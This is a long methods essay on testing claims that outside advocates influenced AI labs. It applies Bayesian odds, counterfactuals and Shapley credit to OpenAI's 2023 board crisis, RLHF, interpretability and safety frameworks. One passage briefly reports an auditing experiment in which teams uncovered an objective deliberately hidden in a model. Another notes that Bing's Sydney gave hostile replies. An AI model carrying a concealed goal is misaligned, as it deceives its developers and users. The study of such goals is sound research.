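Mahoney (2012), in *The Logic of Process Tracing Tests in the Social Sciences*, points out that passing a hoop test means more when the required evidence is rare. If the report was on every front page, it would have reached the chief executive whether or not it persuaded her. The claim passes a much harder test if she was one of only three people outside the non-profit who had a copy.

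The same evidence can also count as a different test under different assumptions. Collier illustrates this with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which one murder suspect is a timid man. A detective who thinks timid people never commit savage murders will rule him out, while one who thinks they seldom do will only doubt his guilt. In the lab example, someone who assumes that the chief executive had to read the report would reject the claim of influence if no copy could be found, but a colleague might have summarised it for her over the phone.

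Fairfield and Charman would drop the four names because evidence supports a claim by degrees rather than passing or failing it. The names are still useful when planning a search, since they remind an investigator to look for evidence that would refute a claim as well as evidence that would support it.

### When rivals work together

The report and the late chips could both have contributed to the delay. In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits Sherry Zaks with a fuller account of how rival explanations relate. Besides mutually exclusive explanations, Zaks added three other possibilities, which she called coincident, congruent and inclusive. When explanations are compatible, evidence for one is not automatically evidence against the other. For example, an invoice proving that the chips came late would not show that the chief executive ignored the report.

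Fairfield and Charman recommend rewriting compatible explanations as a set of statements of which only one can be true. Assuming that nothing else could have caused the delay, there are four possibilities:

- The report was enough on its own, and the late chips were not.
- The late chips were enough on their own, and the report was not.
- Either would have been enough.
- Neither was enough, but together they were.

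Outside influence made a difference to the delay only under the first and fourth statements.

### From evidence to odds

Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, shows how to combine several pieces of evidence:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × first likelihood ratio × second likelihood ratio × …

If someone thought the odds were 1:3 that the report had caused the delay, and then found the email to the friend, they would multiply 1/3 by 20. The new odds would be about 6.7:1, a probability of about 87%.

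An email saying that the report changed the chief executive's mind already shows that it reached her, so we should not multiply again by 1.9 to account for that. As with ties in a network, we can multiply the ratios only if the items are independent, meaning that once we know which explanation is true, finding one item doesn't change the probability of finding the other. If they are not independent, Fairfield and Charman's rule is to ask how probable each new item is given the explanation and all the evidence already counted.

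### Why did OpenAI's board fire Sam Altman?

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman as chief executive. The claim to test is that the directors would have kept him if not for effective altruism (EA) or beliefs about AI safety. The rival explanation is that they would have fired him over their loss of trust in him alone. The directors could have cared about safety under either explanation.

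The board's six members were Altman, Greg Brockman (the chair), Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. If Altman and Brockman would have voted against the removal, it needed the votes of all four other directors. The claim is therefore true if safety beliefs were necessary for even one of those four votes. The rival explanation requires that loss of trust was enough for all four.

#### Evidence for the safety explanation

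Vinod Khosla, who describes himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed EA within days. In an opinion piece for The Information, he wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism'" and its misapplication could have set back the benefits of AI. Khosla had not taken part in the board's deliberations, and his firm's investment was at risk. He would probably have objected to the directors' beliefs whatever their reasons for acting, so his opinion has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

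The ties he had in mind were real. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, and McCauley also had links to the movement. But the board kept Altman in his job for years while those ties existed, so the ties alone cannot explain why it fired him that November. Like the chain of associations OpenAI's lawyer later drew, they show where a director might have picked up an idea, but not which idea she acted on.

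The Wall Street Journal reported that two days before the firing, OpenAI's leaders had also discussed, on an internal messaging channel, the risk of the press portraying them as effective altruists. One senior executive wrote that the company needed to "uplevel" its "independence". Sutskever was in the channel, and a theory soon circulated online that reading this discussion had turned him against Altman.

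That theory fails a hoop test. It requires Sutskever to have changed his mind on about 15 November, but the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* records him saying that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible until several directors left and most of the board was no longer "obviously friendly with Sam". The discussion might still have affected the timing.

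EA could also have helped cause the firing without any director acting on its ideas. In *OpenAI #12* (2025), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises an account by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal. By that account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board over an article Toner had written, though McCauley had said no such thing. Mowshowitz argues that Altman's allies spread a false story about EA and safety, and that EA and safety mattered only because they gave Altman a motive for trying to remove directors. If he is right, Altman misled a colleague because he was worried about EA, and lost the board's trust as a result. EA's reputation would then be one cause of the firing, even though nobody had adopted its ideas. Mowshowitz shares many of the AI safety community's fears and was defending people who hold them, so his conclusion needs support from other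 sources.

Toner's own words are better evidence of what she believed. After the firing, executives told the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, Toner replied, in even more direct terms, that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. Few company directors would say this, and it suggests that she was willing to sacrifice the company for its mission. But she said it in an argument after the decision, so it is weaker evidence of why she had voted to fire Altman. Someone could also believe that destroying OpenAI might be consistent with its mission without being an effective altruist. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that would be true, though he was sure that these were not.

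#### Evidence that loss of trust was enough

On the first page of his memo, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. He wrote the memo because the independent directors asked him for supporting evidence after discussing the subject. He thought D'Angelo had most likely made the request, and remembered him asking something like whether there were screenshots. The memo therefore shows what the directors were talking about before the vote, which makes it more useful than any explanation they gave afterwards.

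The weakness of Sutskever's memo is its reliance on Mira Murati's screenshots and unchecked accounts. One section concerned whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed review by the safety board for releases. In video testimony in May 2026, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had cleared a model to skip that board, and said she did not believe him (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Her testimony makes it less likely that Sutskever misunderstood her, but it does not add a second witness to what Altman said.

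The episode also fits both explanations. A director who feared catastrophe from AI would be alarmed that a model might not have been reviewed, but even a director with no view on the subject would be alarmed that the chief executive had lied about legal advice.

Some of the directors' reasons for distrusting Altman did not depend on Murati, so they would remain even if she had made an error. According to Mowshowitz's summary of Hagey's account, Altman said that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner found that it had approved only one. McCauley also knew first-hand whether she had called for Toner's removal.

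Toner and McCauley gave their reasons in video testimony at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. Newsday (2026) quotes Toner as saying there was "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to oversight. McCauley described "buckets of concerns", including lies and complaints from senior leaders, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Altman told the court he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

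Both former directors had good reason to emphasise trust. By 2026 a link to EA was damaging, and a board looks more responsible if it removes a chief executive for lying than for ideological reasons. They would therefore probably have given the same general explanation under either account, although the incidents they described can be checked. The jury's rejection of Musk's suit, reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026), does not help decide between the accounts either, because the suit was about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose, not why the board fired Altman.

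#### The WilmerHale review

The law firm WilmerHale conducted the only formal inquiry into Altman's firing whose conclusions are public. A special committee of OpenAI's new board hired the firm on 8 December 2023, after Altman had returned. The lawyers held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firing resulted from a loss of trust and not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. OpenAI also wrote in the summary that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

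OpenAI did not publish the full report (OODA Loop, *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster*, 2024). The summary also leaves out what caused the loss of trust, as Gerut pointed out the day it appeared (*Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*, 2024). OpenAI had a commercial interest in announcing that the crisis had nothing to do with the safety of its products. The review is still evidence against the safety explanation, because the lawyers saw far more than outsiders have, but it is weaker than the number of documents they reviewed suggests.

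The summary is also compatible with one version of the safety explanation. The directors might have had no complaint about any particular product but still thought that a company trying to build extremely powerful AI could not tolerate a dishonest chief executive. McCauley testified about doubts over the board's oversight at a time when "the stakes [for AI safety] were going to get a lot higher". Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) reports that some directors believed that Altman's role "entrusted him with the future of humanity" and that the documents proved he could not be trusted.

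If that is how the directors reasoned, their beliefs about AI made dishonesty seem worse to them, and both explanations apply. The claim would still need evidence that they would have tolerated the same dishonesty without those beliefs. Crediting EA would require further evidence, because OpenAI's stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, so even a director with no ties to the movement was supposed to care about the stakes.

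### An illustrative calculation

The numbers below are invented to show how the weighing works, not to estimate why the board fired Altman. The example starts at odds of 2:1 in favour of the claim that EA or safety beliefs were necessary for the firing, as someone impressed by the directors' ties might.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds for the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | n/a | 2:1 | 67% |
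| Sutskever's memo | 1/3 | 2:3 | 40% |
| WilmerHale summary | 1/2 | 1:3 | 25% |
| Toner's remark | 2 | 2:3 | 40% |

The ratio of 1/3 means that a memo dominated by accusations of lying would be three times as probable if loss of trust was enough than if the claim were true. The summary gets a weaker ratio because OpenAI had reasons to play down safety whatever the truth was. Toner's remark is twice as probable under the claim, so it exactly offsets the summary.

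This calculation treats the memo and the summary as independent. But WilmerHale examined issues that people had raised with the old board, and these presumably included the memo. If the summary only repeats the memo's evidence, its ratio should be 1, which is the same as dropping it. The final odds then become 2 × 1/3 × 2, or 4:3, and the probability rises from 40% to 57%, so whether the claim is probably true depends on a judgement about whether the two sources overlap.

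The lawyers also looked at issues they had identified themselves and interviewed people whom Sutskever had not, so the summary probably adds something, but less than an independent source would. Its ratio might then be 3/4, which would make the final odds even.

Evidence on the other side can overlap too. Someone who starts at 2:1 because of Toner's background has already assumed that she probably held strong views about AI risk, so her remark adds less than it would for someone who knew nothing about her. If it adds nothing, its likelihood ratio is 1 and the first calculation gives 25%.

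### Are such numbers falsely precise?

A sceptic might object that nobody can know whether the ratio for the memo is 1/3 or 2/3, and that a figure such as 40% makes a guess look like a measurement. Fairfield and Charman accept much of this objection, writing that putting numbers on qualitative evidence involves "a substantial dose of arbitrariness", which can limit its value when the evidence is complex. They defend the practice because it helps people find exactly where they disagree and trains them to reason more consistently.

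Two people might disagree about the memo's ratio. One might keep it at 1/3. The other might point out that the directors had asked for screenshots, which can record a contradictory message but seldom record what a director believes about human extinction. On that view, the memo would focus on Altman's conduct under either explanation, so its ratio should be closer to 1. Changing only the ratio, from 1/3 to 2/3, raises the result of the original calculation from 40% to 57%. The two people can now argue about what such a memo would normally contain, which is more useful than repeating that the firing was or was not about safety.

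The political scientist Andrew Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, recalls a similar defence from his colleague Macartan Humphreys, that Bayesian analysis makes transparent the judgements researchers had to make anyway. Anyone who says that the memo "strongly suggests" a loss of trust has already compared how likely the memo would be under different explanations, without showing the reader that comparison.

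To limit the damage from arbitrary numbers, Fairfield and Charman also suggest starting with equal odds, trying several starting points, or publishing only the likelihood ratios so that readers can supply their own starting odds. With equal starting odds, the calculation above gives a probability of 25% if the summary is independent of the memo and 40% if it adds nothing. A reader who starts there will doubt the claim in both cases, but one who starts at 2:1 will find it more likely true than false if the summary adds nothing, and more likely false if the summary is independent.

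They recommend a logarithmic scale, like the decibel scale for loudness, so that strong and weak evidence are easier to compare. On this scale, odds of 2:1 are worth about 3 points and a ratio of 1/3 is worth about −4.8. The original calculation becomes 3 − 4.8 − 3 + 3 = −1.8, or odds of 2:3. This makes the sum easier to follow but doesn't make the underlying judgements more certain.

The calculation also allows for only two explanations. Sutskever had his own grievance, because he believed Altman had told him and a colleague, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. An investigator who thought a struggle over authority might be the real cause would have to add it as a third explanation and redo the calculation. The memo might support that explanation as much as it supports loss of trust.

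### When missing evidence counts

No director says in any published message that Altman's conduct would have been tolerable at a company not building dangerous technology. How much this counts against the safety explanation depends on how likely such a message was to exist, survive and become public.

Suppose that, if the claim were true, there was a 50% chance that a director would write such a message, a 40% chance that it would survive and a 50% chance that it would become public. The chance of seeing it would be only 10% (0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5). If nobody would have written it under the rival explanation, its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.9, which lowers a 40% estimate to about 38%. If the three chances were instead 90%, 95% and 95%, the message would be public about 81% of the time, and its absence would lower the same estimate to about 11%.

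The records of Altman's firing are closer to the first case. Sutskever sent his memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared it would leak. He also wrote a memo criticising Brockman. His lawyers have a copy but had not handed it over by his deposition. They said Musk's side had never asked for it. Sutskever's lawyer also cited attorney-client privilege in telling him not to reveal anything he had learned from his lawyers about who else had a copy.

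This secrecy supports neither explanation. Sutskever kept the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the directors' discussions disappear, and he would have feared this whether the discussions were about honesty or human extinction. Lawyers routinely assert privilege, so a sealed document is not proof of a hidden motive.

Some absences of evidence would be more informative. OpenAI could search its own staff's messages, and its lawyer tried to connect Toner with Anthropic, so the company had the means and a motive to find evidence that ideology had driven the firing. If a full search of Sutskever's and Murati's work accounts turned up many complaints about honesty and nothing about slowing AI down, that would count substantially against the claim as it applies to Sutskever. It would reveal much less about Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, who did not work at OpenAI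 and could have discussed their reasons on their own phones.

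## Difference: what the lab would have done anyway

An investigator with a lab's emails and minutes might prove that an outsider's argument persuaded its executives, but can only infer what they would have done without it. The evidence for that comes from the other pressures on the lab, people who were already working on the same idea, and companies that had less contact with the outsiders.

### Whether, when and in what form

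People who say that something "would have happened anyway" may mean that the lab would have acted eventually, that it would have acted just as soon, or that it would have done exactly the same thing. One of these claims can be true while another is false.

Suppose a non-profit's campaign persuaded a lab to begin outside testing in March and publish the results. Without the campaign, a customer's demands would have led to unpublished tests in September. The campaign brought testing forward by six months and made the results public, but the lab would have tested its models anyway. How much the six months matter depends on what the lab released in that time.

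Proof that the lab would have acted eventually refutes only the campaigners' strongest claim, that the lab would never have acted without them. They can still take credit for the tests before September and for the publication of results, but not for every test the lab runs from September on.

### The usual rival causes

Five other causes come up again and again when a lab adopts a safety measure.

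| Rival cause | Why the lab might act without outsiders | Traces to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial need | Customers want models that behave predictably | Requests from sales staff; adoption just before a product launch |
| Regulation | A law requires the measure, or managers expect one to | Adoption just before a deadline; wording that follows the law |
| Liability | Lawyers fear claims for damages | Legal memos; changes soon after a lawsuit |
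| Staff already convinced | Employees held the view before outsiders approached them | Drafts and messages from before the contact |
| Imitation | A competitor has acted and the lab fears looking careless | Internal discussion of the competitor; a borrowed structure |

The importance of each cause changes over time. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to write, follow and publish a safety framework, as METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) explains. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to reduce the risks from them, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Companies published and updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies. Regulation is therefore a serious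 rival explanation for a framework that a company rewrote in 2026, but a much weaker one for Anthropic's policy of September 2023, when neither law existed.

Outsiders may also have worked on the law itself. If so, they still influenced the lab, but through legislators, and whoever makes the claim should say so.

### Multiple discovery

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz invented calculus independently. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) uses their case to show that simple counterfactuals can give odd results. Had either man not invented calculus, the other still would have, so by this measure neither made a difference to whether the world got it.

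People who face the same problem with the same tools often find the same solution, which historians of science call multiple discovery. Staff at the frontier labs read the same papers, attend the same conferences and build very similar models. Many proposals for AI safety also have precedents in older industries, which test products before selling them and stop when a test goes badly. An investigator should expect that somebody else would soon have thought of such an idea, unless it was unusual.

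Calculus also shows why the timing and form of a discovery should be considered separately. Newton worked out his version in the 1660s, about a decade before Leibniz, so without him the invention would have come later. But Leibniz published first, in 1684, and most mathematicians now use his notation. Other people might have learned of calculus at about the same time without Newton, but Leibniz's absence would have changed both when they learned of it and how they wrote it.

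"Someone else would have done it" is too easy to say without evidence. Anyone who says it about a lab should be able to name a person who was working on the idea and show that this person had the time, money and authority to get it adopted.

### Building an alternative history

One rule for counterfactual reasoning is to change as little of history as possible. If nobody had ever worried about AI's dangers, there would be no Anthropic, there would have been much less reason to found OpenAI, and thousands of people would have had different careers, so a historian could imagine almost any outcome. It is much easier to reason about one researcher taking a different job in 2017, with everything else the same up to that day. The best changes are ones that nearly happened, since they require the least invention.

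The other rule is to assume that known trends continue. If models were improving and companies were preparing to sell them, both should continue in the alternative history unless the change would have stopped them. The alternative history should also account for how other people would respond. A lab that fails to hire one researcher will usually hire another, and a company that misses an idea this year may read about it next year.

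Even a careful alternative history becomes less reliable as it gets longer, because each step depends on the ones before it. A claim that a policy would have come six months later is easier to defend than a claim about what the industry would have looked like a decade later.

### Did safety researchers speed up training from human feedback?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training AI models to behave as people want. Reviewers compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly. OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022. Much of the early work on RLHF came from people who hoped it would make advanced AI safer. Some others in the AI safety community accuse them of making AI more profitable and so speeding up a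 dangerous race.

Paul Christiano, who later founded ARC, was the best known of these researchers. He answered the accusation in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He first wrote about the idea in 2015 and worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He was an insider during those years, so the case is about whether people with safety motives changed what a lab did, rather than about informal influence from outside.

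Christiano's answers differ for each kind of counterfactual. He thought someone was certain to develop RLHF eventually. Without OpenAI's early work, which came before RLHF mattered much commercially, companies would have adopted it once it did. They might also have settled for cruder methods that gave developers less control over the goals a model learned.

He would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models put him among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI progress, but not among the top ten. He guessed that he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. These last two estimates are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

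#### The case that he underestimated it

The most detailed reply came from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared. He argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the same effect as about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he considered the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3, OpenAI's earlier language model.

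Habryka also denied that others would have done the same soon. By his count, a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system except Anthropic, where many of the same people now worked. (The gap was in fact nearly two and a half years, which helps his argument.)

Christiano replied that ChatGPT had succeeded mainly because it was easy to use, talked directly to the public and revealed several years of progress that most people had missed. He thought a version trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Without a release like ChatGPT, he thought the public would probably have noticed the progress when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT came out.

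OpenAI had released two similar versions of GPT-3.5, which gave some evidence of how much RLHF improved a model. One was fine-tuned on answers that reviewers rated highly, and the other was trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen direct comparisons in which RLHF brought a real but modest improvement. But OpenAI might have changed other things between the two versions, and a company worried about its chatbot embarrassing it in public cares about more than average quality.

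Habryka's counterexample was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023. He took it to show what a product without RLHF would be like, and called it "economically unviable". But his evidence for how Microsoft had trained Sydney was another commenter's guess, and a third commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney also searched the web, so users could plant pages to provoke hostile replies. With so many differences, the comparison can't isolate the effect of RLHF.

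#### Whom to remove from the story

Christiano believed that the team behind ChatGPT, led by John Schulman, would have developed RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman also had safety motives and might have listened if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. He wanted an example from another company, where the team had no connection to Christiano. DeepMind would not have been an independent example either, since Geoffrey Irving, who had led OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models, later moved there.

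Christiano and Habryka were partly imagining different histories. Christiano imagined the field without himself but with Schulman still in it, whereas Habryka came closer to imagining it without anyone who had safety motives. Habryka's version leaves fewer people to make the same discovery, so Christiano could be right that he made a difference of days even if the wider community made a difference of months.

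Christiano and Habryka also argued about what $10 billion meant. Christiano objected that if every cause of the AI boom got as much credit as Habryka was giving ChatGPT, the total would far exceed the whole boom. Habryka explained that he was counting perhaps $200 billion to $500 billion of investment in 2023, so his figure was only 2 to 5% of it. Christiano said he could probably accept that, and they compared estimates in weeks.

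| What the estimate leaves out of history | Whose estimate | How much later powerful AI would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano's own work, 2017 to 2020 | Christiano | A few days |
| The release of ChatGPT | Christiano | 1 to 4 weeks |
| ChatGPT's effect on investment and competition | Habryka | 8 to 16 weeks |

Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which by his figures would be at least four to eight weeks. These numbers are all guesses. Habryka raised his estimate by half when he read that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users, but the user count only helps to show how much ChatGPT mattered, not how much of its success came from RLHF.

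#### Using one counterfactual for benefits and harms

Habryka remembered that supporters of RLHF research used to argue it was worth doing because it might not happen otherwise. If he remembered correctly, those supporters could not later excuse its harms by saying it was bound to happen. Another reader argued that Christiano's work either achieved nothing, because other people would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm, because they would not have.

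Christiano answered that "Doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that most work in science and engineering has this kind of effect. That defeats the dilemma, but anyone who credits him with letting later safety research start a year sooner must also count a year of earlier commercial use. Christiano accepted that there was some downside but thought the benefit was larger. He also conceded that most of the research he had hoped to build on RLHF did not work well with models of GPT-3's size, so safety researchers could have waited, which reduces the benefit of having started early.

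On this evidence, labs would very likely have adopted RLHF without Christiano. How long they would have taken is much less certain. The best evidence on timing would be plans from 2018 to 2021 by researchers with no ties to his group.

### Who made interpretability research grow?

A similar argument took place on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 about interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model when it produces an answer. A former journalist admitted that he had been wrong to dismiss the movement's interest in AI in 2015. A sceptical reader replied that being right about AI did not mean the movement had changed anything. He wrote that companies would probably have paid for interpretability research anyway, because customers do not want a black box.

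The sceptic was asking whether the community had made interpretability research start earlier or grow faster, but defenders first argued that the research was useful. They cited an experiment in which three teams with access to a model's internal workings and training data found an objective that its developers had deliberately hidden in it, while a fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. This is evidence that interpretability can be useful, although the three successful teams could also search the training data. It doesn't show who caused the research to happen, and another commenter had to point out that this was the sceptic's question.

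One defender then counted citations of each company's interpretability papers from the previous year and compared the counts with the companies' scores from AI Lab Watch, a project that rates labs on safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind came first, OpenAI was some way behind, and the other companies were far behind OpenAI. He warned that his search was crude and that Anthropic's habit of not posting papers on the usual preprint server affected its count, but he expected the same order under almost any definition of interpretability.

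The ranking is a problem for the purely commercial explanation, since companies near the bottom have customers too, but it is weak evidence that the community made the difference. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have many researchers and publish often, which would raise their citation counts in most fields. A safety rating that gives companies credit for publishing safety research will also tend to correlate with a count of such papers. A single year's citations don't show when the research started or how quickly it grew.

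For a better test, an investigator could record when each company set up its first interpretability team, how many people joined each year, and where they had worked or studied before. If teams grew soon after safety funders began paying for training in the subject, and mostly by hiring people who had received that training, the case that the funders sped up this growth would be much stronger. It would be stronger still if similar research areas that the funders had ignored grew more slowly at the same companies.

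Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, is central to any such history. The former journalist credited him with more or less founding mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the individual computations inside a model. A test of the community's influence should keep Olah in the alternative history and remove only what the community changed about his choices, such as whom he worked with or how urgent he thought the subject was. He was already doing AI research at Google when the journalist met him at an effective altruism conference in 2015, so removing him entirely would test his own importance instead.

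### Comparing companies after the Seoul summit

Researchers can check claims about what a lab would have done anyway by comparing real companies. If the AI safety community caused labs to adopt safety frameworks, companies with close ties to it should have adopted them more often, or sooner, than companies with few ties.

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) names them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks by the end of that month. Of the other thirteen, seven later published one: Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a page that tracks these documents, lists Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu among those that had not. IBM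 had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered only AI that runs on its devices.

The timing suggests that the governments' request mattered a great deal. The companies were due to publish by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In March 2025 METR counted twelve published frameworks, including those of Magic and NVIDIA, which had joined the commitments later. In December it counted the same twelve. Many companies published around the deadline and no new ones followed for nine months, as one would expect if the deadline was driving adoption. As with the British request in 2023, though, the governments may have been passing on METR's idea.

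A public promise did not lead every company to publish a framework. When the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, Meta and xAI had frameworks, but Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) did not. Mistral and Zhipu had both made the promise in Seoul. The institute describes Mistral's leaders as consistently playing down severe risks, which might explain why nobody there made sure the promise was kept. Z.ai's case is harder to explain, because its chief executive was the only one in the institute's index who had signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The institute campaigns on AI risk and its grades reflect its views, but anyone can check whether a company has published a framework.

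Some of these companies also have more contact with the community than they appear to. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, co-wrote the framework of the Emirati company G42, according to SaferAI's founder (Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*). xAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, on one of its tests, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, had spoken about AI takeover at an effective altruism conference in 2015. METR offers advice to any frontier lab that asks. An investigator would have to check each company's contacts before assuming that the community had not influenced it.

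### Difference-in-differences

Economists have a standard way to make such comparisons, called difference-in-differences. They measure how much the outcome changed in a group exposed to some influence and subtract how much it changed in a group that was not:

estimated effect = (close firms after − close firms before) − (distant firms after − distant firms before)

Suppose no firm has a framework at first. Some years later, 100% of the firms close to the community and 50% of the distant firms have one. The community's estimated effect is (100 − 0) − (50 − 0), or 50 percentage points. The method uses the distant firms to estimate what the close firms would have done without the community, so it assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

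Imitation breaks that assumption and makes the estimate too low. Perhaps only 20% of distant firms would have adopted frameworks if they had not been copying the close ones. If the close firms would also have reached 20% without the community, its true effect on them was 80 points, and the method missed 30 of those points. The community's ideas also reached the distant firms through the competitors they copied, but the formula subtracted the resulting adoption as if it would have happened without the community.

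The way companies begin can make the estimate too high. Suppose instead that nobody imitated anyone, but that the close firms had founders who already worried about AI, and that 80% of these firms would have adopted frameworks without any outside advice. The outsiders' true effect was then 20 points, and the other 30 came from the founders. (If the community had also shaped the founders' views, it might deserve some of those 30 points, but that would be a claim about how the companies began.)

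Both errors can occur together. If distant firms would have reached only 20% without imitation, and safety-minded founders would have added 30 points to that at the close firms, the true effect of outside advice would be 50 points. The errors would cancel out and the original estimate would be right, but nobody could tell this from the adoption figures.

The real figures are close to the invented ones. In August 2023 no company had a framework. By March 2025 all three of the earliest adopters had one, as did seven of the other thirteen original signatories (54%). Treating the early adopters as the close firms gives an estimate of 46 percentage points. But Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, so the comparison group had unusually good opportunities to imitate the early adopters.

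The definition of a framework matters even more. In METR's December 2025 count, all three early adopters had set conditions for halting a model's development, but only three of the other thirteen companies (Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had done so. Counting only frameworks with such conditions raises the estimate to 77 points. Perhaps the community influenced what companies promised more than whether they published something called a framework.

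The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all since diluted or dropped those pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors did. In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios interpreted this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a lasting replacement. The three close firms and the more distant one all retreated, which suggests that competition affected them regardless of their ties. Because there are only three close firms, a change of mind at one can move any of these estimates by 33 percentage points, so the estimates are better for comparing explanations than for measuring influence.

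### When more than one outsider was enough

Sometimes a lab has more reasons to act than it needs. Suppose a lab will adopt a safety policy only if a senior employee champions it and at least one outsider supplies a reason to act now. A senior employee champions the policy, an evaluation group offers a worked-out proposal, and a government asks the lab to publish a policy. With the employee's support, either the proposal or the government's request would have been enough.

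Either the government's request or the evaluator's proposal would have been enough on its own for the lab to adopt the policy. Neither outsider therefore made a difference, if we test by removing one at a time. But if both had been absent, the lab would not have adopted the policy. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. So outsiders did matter, even though neither one was necessary.

#### Sharing the credit

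The Shapley value is a way to divide credit in such cases. If the three parties arrive one at a time, the party whose arrival makes the policy possible gets the credit. Each party's share is its average credit over every possible order of arrival.

| Order of arrival | Who makes the policy possible |
|---|---|
| Champion, evaluator, government | Evaluator |
| Champion, government, evaluator | Government |
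| Evaluator, champion, government | Champion |
| Evaluator, government, champion | Champion |
| Government, champion, evaluator | Champion |
| Government, evaluator, champion | Champion |

The champion gets the credit in four of the six orders, a share of 2/3. The evaluator and the government each get it in one order, a share of 1/6. The champion's share is larger because nobody else could do the champion's job, while either outsider could replace the other. Sempere gets the same split for an organisation with one vacancy and two equally good applicants, where the organisation receives 2/3 of the credit for the work and each applicant receives 1/6. With three applicants, the organisation's share rises to 3/4.

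#### The case for Shapley values

Shapley values always add up to the whole effect, while simple counterfactuals often don't. In the lab example, simple counterfactuals give the champion all the credit and the outsiders none, which happens to add up to one policy. But if the lab had needed all three parties, each could have claimed the entire policy, for a total of three policies' worth of credit. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* recommends Shapley values for this reason, to keep people from claiming too much credit for joint work. People tend to overestimate their share anyway, so a method that limits the total is useful.

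Sempere also shows how simple counterfactuals can lead people to choose badly. Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to give. Together they can fund one project worth 15 units of good, which needs both donations, or two separate projects worth 10 units each. If both choose the joint project, each can count all 15 units as their own impact, because the project would fail without their donation. That is more than 10, so both choose it and produce 15 units when they could have produced 20. The Shapley value credits each of them with only 7.5 units for the joint project, so the separate projects correctly look better.

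People's Shapley values don't depend on the order in which they act. An evaluator who waited until a champion had done most of the work and then made the last contribution could not claim all the credit for the policy.

#### The case against

Using Shapley values to choose between projects can lead to bad decisions. If Bob has already paid his $1,000 towards the joint project and cannot get it back, Alice can add 15 units by joining him or 10 by funding something else. She should join him, but a simple Shapley calculation credits her with only half of the 15 units, or 7.5, which makes the other project look better. Defenders reply that Alice should treat Bob's payment as fixed and divide credit only among people who have yet to decide. This leads her to the right choice, but when hers is the only decision left, her Shapley value is the same as her simple counterfactual impact.

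A non-profit deciding whether to lobby a lab would face the same problem. If a government is certain to make a request next month that would be enough by itself to get a policy adopted, the non-profit's proposal could receive a sixth of the credit without changing whether the lab adopts the policy. The non-profit's staff would do better to work on the policy's timing or content, or on a different lab.

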